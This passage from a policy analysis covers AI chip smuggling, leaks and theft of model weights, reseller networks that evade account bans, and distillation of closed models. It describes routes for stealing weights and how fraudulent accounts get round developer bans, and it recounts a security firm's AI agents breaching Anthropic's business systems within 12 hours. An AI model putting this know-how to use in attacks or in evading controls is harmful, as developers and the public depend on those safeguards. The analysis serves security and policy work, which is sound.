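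The paper overstates how well the H20 could replace the H100. It puts the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, but the H20's peak 8-bit speed is only 15 percent of the H100's. The paper's evidence also concerns buyers who switched to legal chips and rented computing power, so it does not show that smuggling survives enforcement.

Later evidence for its argument is mixed. The US government restricted the H20 in 2025 and most foreign rentals in November 2026. Chinese companies pay five or six times the American price for a B300 server, which they would not do if they could always find another route at little cost. The controls have evidently made the best chips much harder to get.

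However, new routes keep appearing. The alleged order for Megaspeed through a Japanese company and the CBS News findings about Chinese-owned buyers in the United States suggest that blocking some buyers can make others more useful.

Work by Early and colleagues on American sanctions penalties suggests that enforcement can also deter people it doesn't reach. Server builders, like banks, are probably among the most likely to be deterred because they have large legal businesses to protect, while a broker in Shenzhen has much less to fear.

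The evidence therefore favours pressuring suppliers over blocking routes. A smuggler can switch airports in days and replace a front company in weeks, but may need years to find another insider who controls servers. Losing a few large schemes would hurt the whole trade if they supply most of the small dealers in China, but would matter much less if those dealers mostly find their own chips.

### How to tell a smaller trade from a relocated one

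Seizures are a poor measure of success. They can rise because officials are looking harder or because more chips are moving, and they can fall because smugglers have given up or found another route. A better measure compares what disappears from a blocked route with what appears on others:

share displaced = increase on other routes ÷ decrease on the blocked route

Malaysia's mirror-trade gap with China averaged $1.6 billion a year in 2024 and 2025. Suppose it falls by $1.2 billion, to $400 million, in 2027, while the gaps for Vietnam, India and Japan rise by a total of $900 million. The share displaced would be 75 percent (900 ÷ 1,200), and the trade would have shrunk by $300 million.

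Analysts making this calculation would have to compare the changes with earlier trends, because legal trade in servers is growing in all of these countries. They would also have to count servers as well as dollars, because higher prices could hide a fall in the number traded. Any servers that smugglers began declaring to Chinese customs as some other product would be missing from the figures.

Other data could help to show whether they had:

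| Evidence | If the trade has shrunk | If the trade has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Trade gaps for all of China's suppliers | The total falls | Malaysia's falls and others rise |
| Price in China compared with abroad | Stays high | Rises, then falls back |
| Chips on sale in Chinese online listings | Stay scarce | Recover after a few months |
| Chips abroad that stop answering location checks | Fewer everywhere | Fewer in Malaysia, more elsewhere |

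The black-market price of a B300 server in China rose from about $550,000 to as much as $3.4 million in 2026. If it had risen only as fast as worldwide rental prices, it would have reached about $940,000. Something specific to China must explain most of the difference, but prices alone cannot show whether supply shrank or demand grew.

Location checks would show most clearly whether smuggling had shrunk or moved, if enough owners took part. Chips also stop responding when they break, but fewer than 0.5 percent a year did at the American research centre, so a data centre in Malaysia where 5 percent stopped responding in a year would stand out. If such losses fell in Malaysia and rose in Vietnam, officials would know that the trade had moved and would have the serial numbers of the missing chips.

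## How model weights have leaked or could be stolen

Copied model weights are harder to detect than a missing server, which an inspector can identify with a good inventory. The developer still has every file and may never learn that someone made a copy. Most publicly known cases are therefore ones in which the person who took the weights released them to everyone.

Weights can leave their owner's control in four ways:

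- Someone who received them lawfully, such as a researcher or a customer, passes them on.
- An employee of the developer takes them.
- An outsider breaks into the computers that hold them.
- The owner publishes them, on purpose or by mistake.

Customers and employees may already have access to a model's weights, so one person can leak them without any network, whereas a chip smuggler needs brokers and insiders to get chips. An outsider usually needs more skill, more money or a government's help to steal weights.

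### NovelAI, October 2022

NovelAI, a subscription service that uses AI to write stories and draw pictures, suffered a data breach on 6 October 2022, according to a Wikipedia snapshot on iiab.live. The snapshot mentions only source code, but the service's owner, Anlatan, told the code-sharing site GitHub that a user was distributing its "model and development code". Anlatan had caught the same user doing so once before, which suggests that the first complaint achieved little.

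Anlatan also tried to have copies of the model removed from Google Drive, according to notices quoted in *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Some users in the thread accused the publisher of Anything V3, a popular image model, of building it from the leaked files. Nobody has proved this, but removal is difficult once someone has trained a leaked model further or blended it with another, because the result is a new file under a new name that a search for exact copies will miss.

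It is unclear how quickly the first copies spread. The leak's value was limited because NovelAI had built its image model on Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already public, so the leaked files added only NovelAI's improvements. In July 2023, Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, published a stronger model, SDXL, which gave most users less reason to want the stolen one.

### LLaMA, March 2023

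Meta announced its LLaMA language models on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the whole package. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to one another, so no single company hosts the file.

The package held four models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, they total about 236 gigabytes, which an ordinary home connection of 100 megabits a second could download in a little over five hours.

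On 20 March, about two and a half weeks after the leak, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove a repository (a shared project folder) that helped people download LLaMA. Other users had already copied the repository so many times that GitHub applied the request to 403 repositories. The request presumably made LLaMA harder for casual users to find, but it could not remove the copies that people were exchanging through BitTorrent or had on their own computers.

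The source was probably someone whose application Meta had approved, though nobody has publicly identified the person. A leak was likely if Meta approved many applicants. If 1,000 people received the files and each had a 1 in 200 chance of passing them on, the chance of at least one leak would be over 99 percent (1 − 0.995^1000). With 20 recipients, it would be just under 10 percent.

Meta made the leak largely irrelevant in July 2023 by publishing LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, with a licence that let most companies use it commercially. Few people had a reason to use the older, unlicensed copy after that. A leak from a developer that never intended to publish its weights would stay relevant until a competitor published something as good.

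### Miqu, January 2024

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. A link appeared on 4chan the same day, and within days another user had converted the weights to a higher-precision format. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that the model came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in early user tests it also matched or beat Mixtral, the best model that the French developer Mistral had published.

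Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that the model was Mistral's and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer. Mistral had made the model by training Llama 2 further, and had given selected customers a compressed copy. Mensch said the copy was watermarked, meaning it carried a hidden mark that Mistral could recognise. The watermark may have helped Mistral trace the leak, but it did not prevent the copying.

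Mensch left a comment on the model's page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but seems not to have asked Hugging Face to take the files down. Mensch's Hugging Face profile still listed the comment about ten months later, so the model's page was probably still up.

Mistral could be relaxed about the Miqu leak because it already considered the model old. In April 2024, Mistral published a larger model, Mixtral 8x22B, and Meta published Llama 3. Miqu had been among the best openly available models for less than three months.

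No public account of the three leaks mentions a buyer. The people who spread the files were mostly enthusiasts who gave them away, and they had no smuggling routes, front companies or bribed officials to maintain. The known leaks therefore provide very little evidence about how a commercial network for stolen weights would behave.

### An accidental leak of code in 2026

There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft or leak of a leading closed model's weights from 2025 or 2026. Some news reports from those years use the phrase "model theft" for cases that don't involve copying weights. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), for example, describes Anthropic's complaint that Chinese firms had used networks of accounts to extract its Claude model's abilities, a method known as distillation.

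The same OECD entry also covers a real leak, though of source code rather than model weights. In March 2026, a packaging error exposed about 500,000 lines of the code behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic then had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed from GitHub, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*. One programmer had already used AI to rewrite the code in other programming languages, and that version stayed online.

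Source code is easier to release by accident than weights, because developers ship the code of a tool like Claude Code to customers, while a closed model's weights normally stay on the developer's servers. Weight files are also far larger. But the Claude Code leak suggests that removal requests work no better in 2026 than they did for LLaMA, even when the company acts quickly and the hosting site cooperates.

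### RAND's ranking of attackers and defences

A leaker with lawful access to weights has an easy job compared with a foreign spy agency. The American research organisation RAND (2024) set out the range in *Securing AI Model Weights*, based partly on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It divides attackers into five groups by their resources and defines a matching security level (SL) for each. A developer at a given level can probably stop attackers in that group and all weaker ones:

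| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up-to-date software, login checks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Tight limits on who can use the weights and how |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Limits built into hardware, isolated storage |
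| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Storage cut off from outside networks, eight independent layers of defence |

Model weights are attractive to thieves because the developer has already paid for training. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. For $78 million, someone who already had the weights could have generated almost 12 trillion words.

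RAND lists 38 kinds of attack in nine categories, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Experts thought that only state-level attackers were likely to succeed at eight of the 38, so a developer that prepares only for criminals could overlook those eight. Strength in one area also doesn't make up for weakness in another, so eight layers of defence around the main copy of the weights are useless if a second copy sits on a poorly protected machine.

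SL2 isn't designed to stop insiders, and RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a developer at that level. Some of its experts said the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical. The LLaMA arithmetic shows why the number matters, although a developer can watch its employees far more closely than Meta could watch outside researchers.

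RAND's experts also disagreed about limiting how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days to copy, and at ten kilobytes a second more than three years. Such a limit would be a strong defence if it worked, but a company with millions of customers has to send out a great deal of text, and a strict limit could interfere with its service. Some of the experts thought a limit would be little burden, and others thought it would be both harmful and ineffective.

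In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts agreed much less about the top levels than about the bottom ones. Some believed SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The higher levels are therefore better understood as informed estimates than as tested standards.

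### What laboratories disclose about their security

Outsiders can't confidently say which level the leading laboratories have reached. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, a researcher offered an estimate but noted that the answer was "not publicly stated anywhere". The speaker added that developers were increasingly confining weights to data centres, but that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own computers, including laptops. Any laboratory that still allowed this would fail one of RAND's requirements for SL2.

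Anthropic has said more than most companies about how it protects its weights. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stronger protection, aimed chiefly at criminals and other non-state attackers. It did not claim to be safe from a government that specifically targeted it. That roughly corresponds to aiming for RAND's SL3. The company may have raised its aims since then, but a statement of aims is weaker evidence than an independent test.

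Work on the highest security level was still at an early stage in 2026. A first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published that May, sets out requirements for data centres meant to withstand the strongest states. No one could judge whether such a standard works until laboratories had built to it, and RAND had warned that some of the measures might take years.

There is also no well-established system for checking what laboratories say about their security. A RAND study of how governments enforce security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries concluded that a working system needs capable institutions, clear requirements, and ways to verify compliance and punish failure. AI developers mostly set their own requirements and report on themselves.

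### Two incidents in October 2026

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, on a charge of planting a recording device in a conference room used by executives. Staff had found the recorder on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Alfozan nearby about six times in September. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and according to the FBI it filmed Alfozan checking behind the television.

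OpenAI fired Alfozan and said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, and the trial begins on 20 January 2027 (Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

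Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with espionage, but some of their allegations hint at ties to a foreign government. They allege that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, and that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets that Alfozan's wife and son used to leave for Saudi Arabia that month, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). Neither allegation establishes who, if anyone, was meant to receive the recordings.

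A microphone could pick up what executives and engineers know about building models, which may be nearly as valuable to a competitor as the weights, but it cannot copy the weights themselves. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some of this knowledge. Unlike weights, the knowledge is spread across documents, messages and people's memories, so a developer can't lock it in one place. If the charge is true, the case shows that insiders are a risk, but it isn't an example of weight theft.

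In the second incident, the security startup Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems. Cathedral said its AI agents entered through third-party software in less than 12 hours and reached Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems (Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The data they reached included salary details and internal messages.

Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said Cathedral had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the rules for outside security testers, while Cathedral said it had followed normal research standards (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Anthropic's monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off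 the access that day (AiSeek, 2026, *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours*).

This intrusion is poor evidence of whether model weights could be stolen, because companies usually protect their most valuable files better than their sales records. Its speed is more worrying, because if a small firm's AI agents can find a way into a leading laboratory's office systems in half a day, many more groups may be able to attempt a first step that used to need a skilled team.

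### How many thefts could stay secret

The publicly known cases are a badly skewed sample. A leak becomes public when the leaker posts the files on a site like 4chan, but a government that steals weights has good reason to keep quiet, because publicity would prompt the developer to improve its security and might bring sanctions. The developer may not notice the theft, or may tell only the authorities.

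Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also notes that such intruders usually go undetected for years, so a theft in 2025 might not be discovered until 2028 or later.

A simple calculation shows how little the absence of public cases proves. Suppose a developer notices one theft in four, the same rate that Epoch AI assumed for chip smuggling, and that one in five of those becomes public. The public would then hear of 5 percent of thefts. These are the chances of hearing about none at all:

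| Thefts that really happened | Chance that none is public |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |

On these assumptions, ten thefts would more often than not leave no public record. Both rates are invented, and different rates would give different results. The calculation is also not evidence that any theft took place. An empty public record is only slightly less likely if a few states have stolen weights than if nobody has.

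In setting its levels, RAND also assumes that the thief is foreign and works in secret. A developer would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government, because officials could demand the files. This matters for Chinese laboratories as well as American ones, and outsiders might never hear of such a demand.

Stolen weights may be easiest to recognise when someone offers the model to the public. Mistral could look for its watermark in Miqu because the model was on a public website. If a government ran a stolen model on its own computers, for its own analysts or weapons designers, the developer would have nothing to examine.

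## Whether an illicit trade in model weights would last

A chip smuggler who sells a server no longer has it, whereas someone who sells stolen weights can keep a perfect copy and sell it again, and so can the buyer. Weights are therefore easier to spread than chips, but harder to build a business on because any buyer can become a competitor.

### What it takes to copy and run a large model

A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up about a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) a second,

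copying time = 8 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 8,000 seconds

or about 2.2 hours. A laboratory can slow a thief by limiting how much data leaves its computers, but that limit does nothing to someone who already has the file. Each further copy costs a few hours and the price of a drive.

Running the model costs far more. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a terabyte of weights takes at least 13 of them, or in practice two eight-chip servers. A single B300 server can hold the model in less than half its memory, but it cost about $620,000 in the United States in November 2026 and up to $3.4 million in Shenzhen.

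An intelligence agency with a few hundred analysts might need only a handful of servers. A company offering the model to the public would need many more. If 10 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, the company would have to produce 100 billion tokens a day. At 10,000 tokens a second, one server produces 864 million a day, so the company would need 116 servers even if demand never varied. They would cost about $72 million at the American price and $394 million at the peak Shenzhen price.

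Demand for stolen weights therefore depends on the supply of chips, legal or smuggled, but only partly, because a company that already runs its own model could run the stolen one on the same servers. The company would also need software that suits the stolen model. Weights from a laboratory that uses Google's processors, for example, might need substantial engineering before they ran well on Nvidia's.

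The two goods differ on most of the points that affect whether a trade lasts:

| | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Making another unit | Takes an advanced factory | Takes a few hours |
| Repeat custom | Buyers return for more chips and newer ones | One copy of each model is enough |
| Tracing | Serial numbers, trade records, location checks | Difficult unless someone offers the model publicly |
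| Loss of value | Usually gradual, over years | Often within months, as open models improve |
| What the buyer needs | Power, cooling and repairs | Chips, suitable software and skilled staff |

### The argument that a leak is permanent

One position is that a leak cannot be undone. When police seize a smuggled server, its owner no longer has it, but when they seize a drive of stolen weights, they cannot confirm that it was the only copy.

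When a leaked model reaches the public, at least one copy will probably survive. Suppose 500 people have downloaded a model, and each is 99 percent likely to delete it within a few years. The chance that every copy disappears is 0.99^500, or less than 1 percent. The removal requests that followed the LLaMA and Claude Code leaks made the files harder to find but left copies in circulation.

The permanence of a theft matters most for models that could help someone do serious harm. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers and improve the safeguards, but it can do none of this for a stolen copy on someone else's machine. The copy would remain a particular danger until anyone could get a similar model elsewhere, which might take a long time if open developers deliberately left out the dangerous ability.

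Copies of stolen weights can last permanently even if nobody trades them. After a public leak nobody has to pay for the weights, so a widespread leak destroys the thief's business.

### The argument that no lasting market forms

The opposing position starts from the idea that a thief would struggle to charge for the same model more than once. Suppose ten companies would each pay $10 million for a stolen model. If none could pass it on, the thief could earn $100 million. But the first buyer can recover some of its money by selling copies at $5 million, the second buyer can then undercut the first, and the price soon falls towards the cost of copying. Companies that foresee this will wait for a cheaper copy.

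A thief could ask a buyer to pay more for exclusive possession of the weights, but the buyer would have to trust the thief to delete all other copies. The buyer would also have trouble checking the weights before paying, because a swindler who had none could fake a demonstration by passing the buyer's questions to the developer's paid service.

Time also works against the seller. In late 2026 the best open models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind the best closed ones. As an illustration, take a gap of six months, and suppose that a stolen model is worth $3 million a month to its buyer at first and that this benefit falls steadily to nothing as open models catch up. The total value is

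½ × 6 months × $3 million = $9 million

A buyer who gets the files three months late receives only the remaining value, ½ × 3 × $1.5 million, or $2.25 million. A thief who needs three months to find a customer therefore loses three-quarters of the value. The known leaked models also had short useful lives. Meta's Llama 2 overtook the leaked LLaMA models in about four and a half months, and Miqu's useful life was less than three months.

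The result depends heavily on the gap. If the gap doubled to 12 months and the benefit still fell by half a million dollars a month, the stolen model would start out worth $6 million a month. Its total value would be $36 million, four times as much as with a six-month gap. Anyone who relies on open models to make theft unprofitable assumes that open developers will stay close behind.

A supplier could overcome the single-copy problem by stealing each new model as it appeared. The customer would then have a reason to come back, much as chip buyers do. The supplier would need to keep its access to the laboratory, through an insider or an undetected intrusion, and each theft would put that access at risk. If each theft had a one in five chance of exposing the insider, the chance of completing four without exposure would be 41 percent (0.8^4).

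An insider who supplied stolen weights would most likely be selling to a government, which could pay the insider directly and would not resell the files because it would want secrecy. That relationship might last for years, but it would be more espionage than a market, and a change in export rules would hardly affect it.

### Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike

Pirated security software gives some evidence of how long people keep using stolen digital goods. Cobalt Strike, first developed in 2012, lets companies test their defences by imitating an attacker. Criminals removed the licence checks from older versions and distributed the cracked copies through illegal marketplaces. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* reports that Microsoft also found Russian, Chinese, Vietnamese and Iranian state groups using cracked copies.

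In March 2023 an American court let Microsoft, a health-care security group and Fortra, the company that owns Cobalt Strike, act against the servers behind these attacks. In July 2024 a police operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593 of them. In March 2025, Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80 percent in two years.

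Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks malicious servers, shows a slower decline. It counts the servers that attackers use to control infected computers. These figures come from Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2024), Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jul* and Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2026), and include Sliver, a free open-source tool that does a similar job:

| Period | Cobalt Strike servers | Sliver servers |
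|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | 5,628 | 800 |
| January–June 2024 | 3,348 | 665 |
| January–June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 |

In the first half of 2025, when Fortra reported the 80 percent fall, the Spamhaus count was only 27 percent lower than in late 2023. It was 23 percent higher than a year earlier, despite the police operation in between. The two measures can differ because one copy can run on many servers, and because Fortra's two-year period began in early 2023, some months before the first count in the table. But Fortra has a commercial interest in reporting success, so the independent count deserves more weight.

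The Spamhaus figure did eventually fall by 80 percent, in the first half of 2026. Attackers' use of Sliver rose sharply over the same period. Between late 2023 and early 2026, Sliver gained 2,208 servers while Cobalt Strike lost 4,518. By the earlier formula for displacement, at most about 49 percent of the loss reappeared as Sliver. Some of Sliver's growth probably came from people who had never used Cobalt Strike. Spamhaus leaves open whether disruption, a change in attackers' preferences or both caused the latest fall.

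Either way, pressure on illicit copies of Cobalt Strike worked best once a good free substitute existed, which is encouraging for anyone who expects open models to displace stolen ones. However, the cracked copies did not vanish. Recorded Future, a company that monitors cyber threats, reported in its *2025 Year in Review* that Cobalt Strike still made up about half of its detections of such attack tools that year, though the share was declining. Cobalt Strike was still among the ten most common malware families in the company's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026).

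Stolen weights would be harder to suppress than Cobalt Strike in one respect. An attacker using Cobalt Strike needs a server that infected computers can reach over the internet, and investigators can look for that server. A company or government can run a stolen model on an internal network without exposing any server to the internet. Coordinated takedowns would therefore work mainly against people who offered a stolen model to the public.

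### The Shadow Brokers' hacking tools

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers said it had hacking tools stolen from the Equation Group, a team widely linked to the US National Security Agency. The Shadow Brokers tried to auction the tools but attracted very little money. In April 2017 they published many of them for free, and later that year they offered a paid monthly subscription to further releases.

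The failed auction fits the view that stolen files are hard to sell. Buyers could not easily inspect the tools, did not know who was selling them and had some reason to expect a free release. The subscription was an attempt to get repeat business from a fixed stock of stolen goods.

Use of the tools lasted much longer than the attempt to sell them. The best known, EternalBlue, let an attacker take over Windows computers through a flaw in how they shared files. Microsoft had issued a patch a month before the release, but many owners had not installed it. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to infect hundreds of thousands of machines.

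SC Magazine's *Attempted cyberattacks using EternalBlue exploit soar in recent months* (2019) reports that two years after the patch, the security company ESET was blocking hundreds of thousands of EternalBlue attacks a day, and its detections reached a record in early 2019. Dark Reading's *EternalBlue Longevity Underscores Patching Problem* reports that more than 100 sources were still using the exploit every day in 2020, although the number of vulnerable servers had dropped steeply. An undated page from Panda Security, an antivirus company, still describes EternalBlue as a danger, mainly to old systems.

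These figures count attempts, and one automated program can make thousands, so they are higher than the number of people involved. They still show that a leaked tool can remain in use for years without anyone selling it.

EternalBlue stopped working on each computer whose owner installed the patch. No patch can disable stolen weights, so in that sense a leaked model should last longer. But people kept using EternalBlue because there were still old machines it could break into, while most users of an old model can download a better one. The leaked weights most likely to stay in use are those that do something newer open models can't or won't do.

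### Selling access instead of files

A buyer can use a closed model without having its weights. Resellers open accounts with the developer, often under false details, and sell access to them. The buyer needs no advanced chips and gets each new version as soon as the developer releases it. Because the model stays on the developer's servers, the buyer has to keep going back to the reseller.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how customers in China get access to Claude, which Anthropic does not offer commercially there or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. They use proxy services that resell access to several companies' models. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and spread its customers' requests across them, so Anthropic could ban any one account without interrupting the business. According to Just Security,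 an online law and policy journal, new accounts replaced the banned ones within hours.

A reseller routinely loses accounts and treats replacing them as a running cost, whereas a chip smuggler can lose a source of supply that took years to find. As an invented example, suppose a service has 20,000 accounts and the developer bans 5 percent of them each day. The service must open 1,000 accounts a day to stay the same size. If each costs $5 in phone numbers, payment cards and labour, replacing them costs about $1.8 million a year, and doubling the ban rate would double that. On figures like these, the service would be cheap to set up and expensive to run, so in the entry-and-exit model it should close fairly soon after its margin disappears.

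Resellers could survive a change in the rules, though. Some of their customers have no interest in training a rival model, and their payment systems and software work with several developers' models, so a service that lost its supply of Claude could sell something else to the same customers the next day. On the available evidence, these proxy services are the closest thing to an established smuggling network for AI models.

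Criminals also buy resold access to AI models. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The post concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", software that uses AI to carry out attacks and that security teams originally built for testing. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC thinks costs have fallen largely because these frameworks are widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets one program use another, in this case an AI model.

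That remark suggests that ordinary attackers can already get what they need without stolen weights. They have a free option for most work and a cheap illicit one when they need a stronger model. Anyone selling stolen weights would have to compete with both, and buyers would also have to find servers to run the weights on.

### Copying a model's abilities through its answers

Some of the resellers' largest customers have been AI laboratories that wanted a closed model's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but American developers forbid rivals from distilling theirs.

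In a memo sent to the House of Representatives committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work. OpenAI had also detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting round its defences, according to Taipei Times (2026). Just Security adds that, by OpenAI's account, DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models.

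Anthropic published its own findings eleven days later. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

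Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies' observations. In DeepSeek's case, it says it traced accounts to individual researchers. Some caution is reasonable because Anthropic competes with all three laboratories and supports export controls. But other American companies, including Google and xAI, have also accused Chinese firms of distillation, according to Mahmood's (2026) written testimony to the same House committee.

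The amount of data was small by the standards of AI training. If the average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens, about 0.3 percent of the more than 10 trillion that developers use to train large models. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, they would cost $480,000, less than the price of a single server. Distillation on this scale can teach an existing model particular skills, but it cannot replace the rest of the training.

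The arithmetic bears on Anthropic's claim that distilling on a large scale requires advanced chips. A common estimate puts training at six operations per active weight per token. For a model that uses 32 billion of its weights at a time,

6 × 32 billion × 32 billion ≈ 6 × 10²¹ operations

Eight H100s, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would need about three weeks, though a large model would need more chips to fit in memory. So a shortage of chips would barely limit this step. It would do much more to limit the training of the underlying model and reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Anthropic says the laboratories also collected tasks for this. Anthropic's claim is therefore right about building a competitive model but overstated for the copying itself.

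A distilled model may also be less capable than it looks, whereas a buyer of stolen weights would get all of the original model's capabilities. In a memo on distillation, the White House official Michael Kratsios said that distilled models can appear comparable to the original on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

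But distillers, unlike a one-time thief, can keep up with a developer's releases. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Because laboratories that distill need answers from the latest models, they will give resellers regular business for as long as closed models are ahead.

### What a change in controls would do

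The United States has no standing export control on weights, so tightening could mean a new licensing rule, another letter to a single company or stronger security at the laboratories. The likely effects differ for each trade:

| | Controls tightened | Controls lifted | Open models catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Fewer thefts, but each copy is worth more | Little change, since theft stays illegal | Existing copies lose most of their value |
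| Resold access | Grows if only some customers lose lawful access | Shrinks if developers then accept those customers | Shrinks to customers who need the best model |
| Distillation | Costs more and probably continues | Continues, since developers still forbid it | Falls, since there is less to learn |

Resellers' business would depend heavily on how a government tightens the rules. A licence requirement that excluded foreigners but left a model available to Americans would create customers for anyone with an American account. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, Anthropic switched them off for everyone, not just foreigners, for 18 days. During that time resellers had no access to sell, and a thief with a copy of the weights would have been the only supplier.

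Lifting export controls would do less to end the resale of access to Claude than to end chip smuggling. Nvidia wants to sell to China but needs permission, whereas Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese companies is its own policy. Anthropic might keep that policy even if the government removed every export rule, in which case the resellers would keep their customers. If Anthropic did begin selling there, a laboratory that wanted to train on Claude's answers would still have to hide this, but it could do so through its own accounts, so the resellers might lose the business.

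Open releases would reduce demand for all three, but they are connected to the illicit trades. Moonshot and MiniMax both publish model weights, and if Anthropic is right, some of the abilities in Chinese open models came from distillation. If American developers stopped distillation, they might therefore slow the open models down. On the earlier assumptions, widening the gap from six months to nine would raise the value of a stolen closed model from $9 million to just over $20 million, so a laboratory that gets better at blocking distillation will have more reason to worry about theft.
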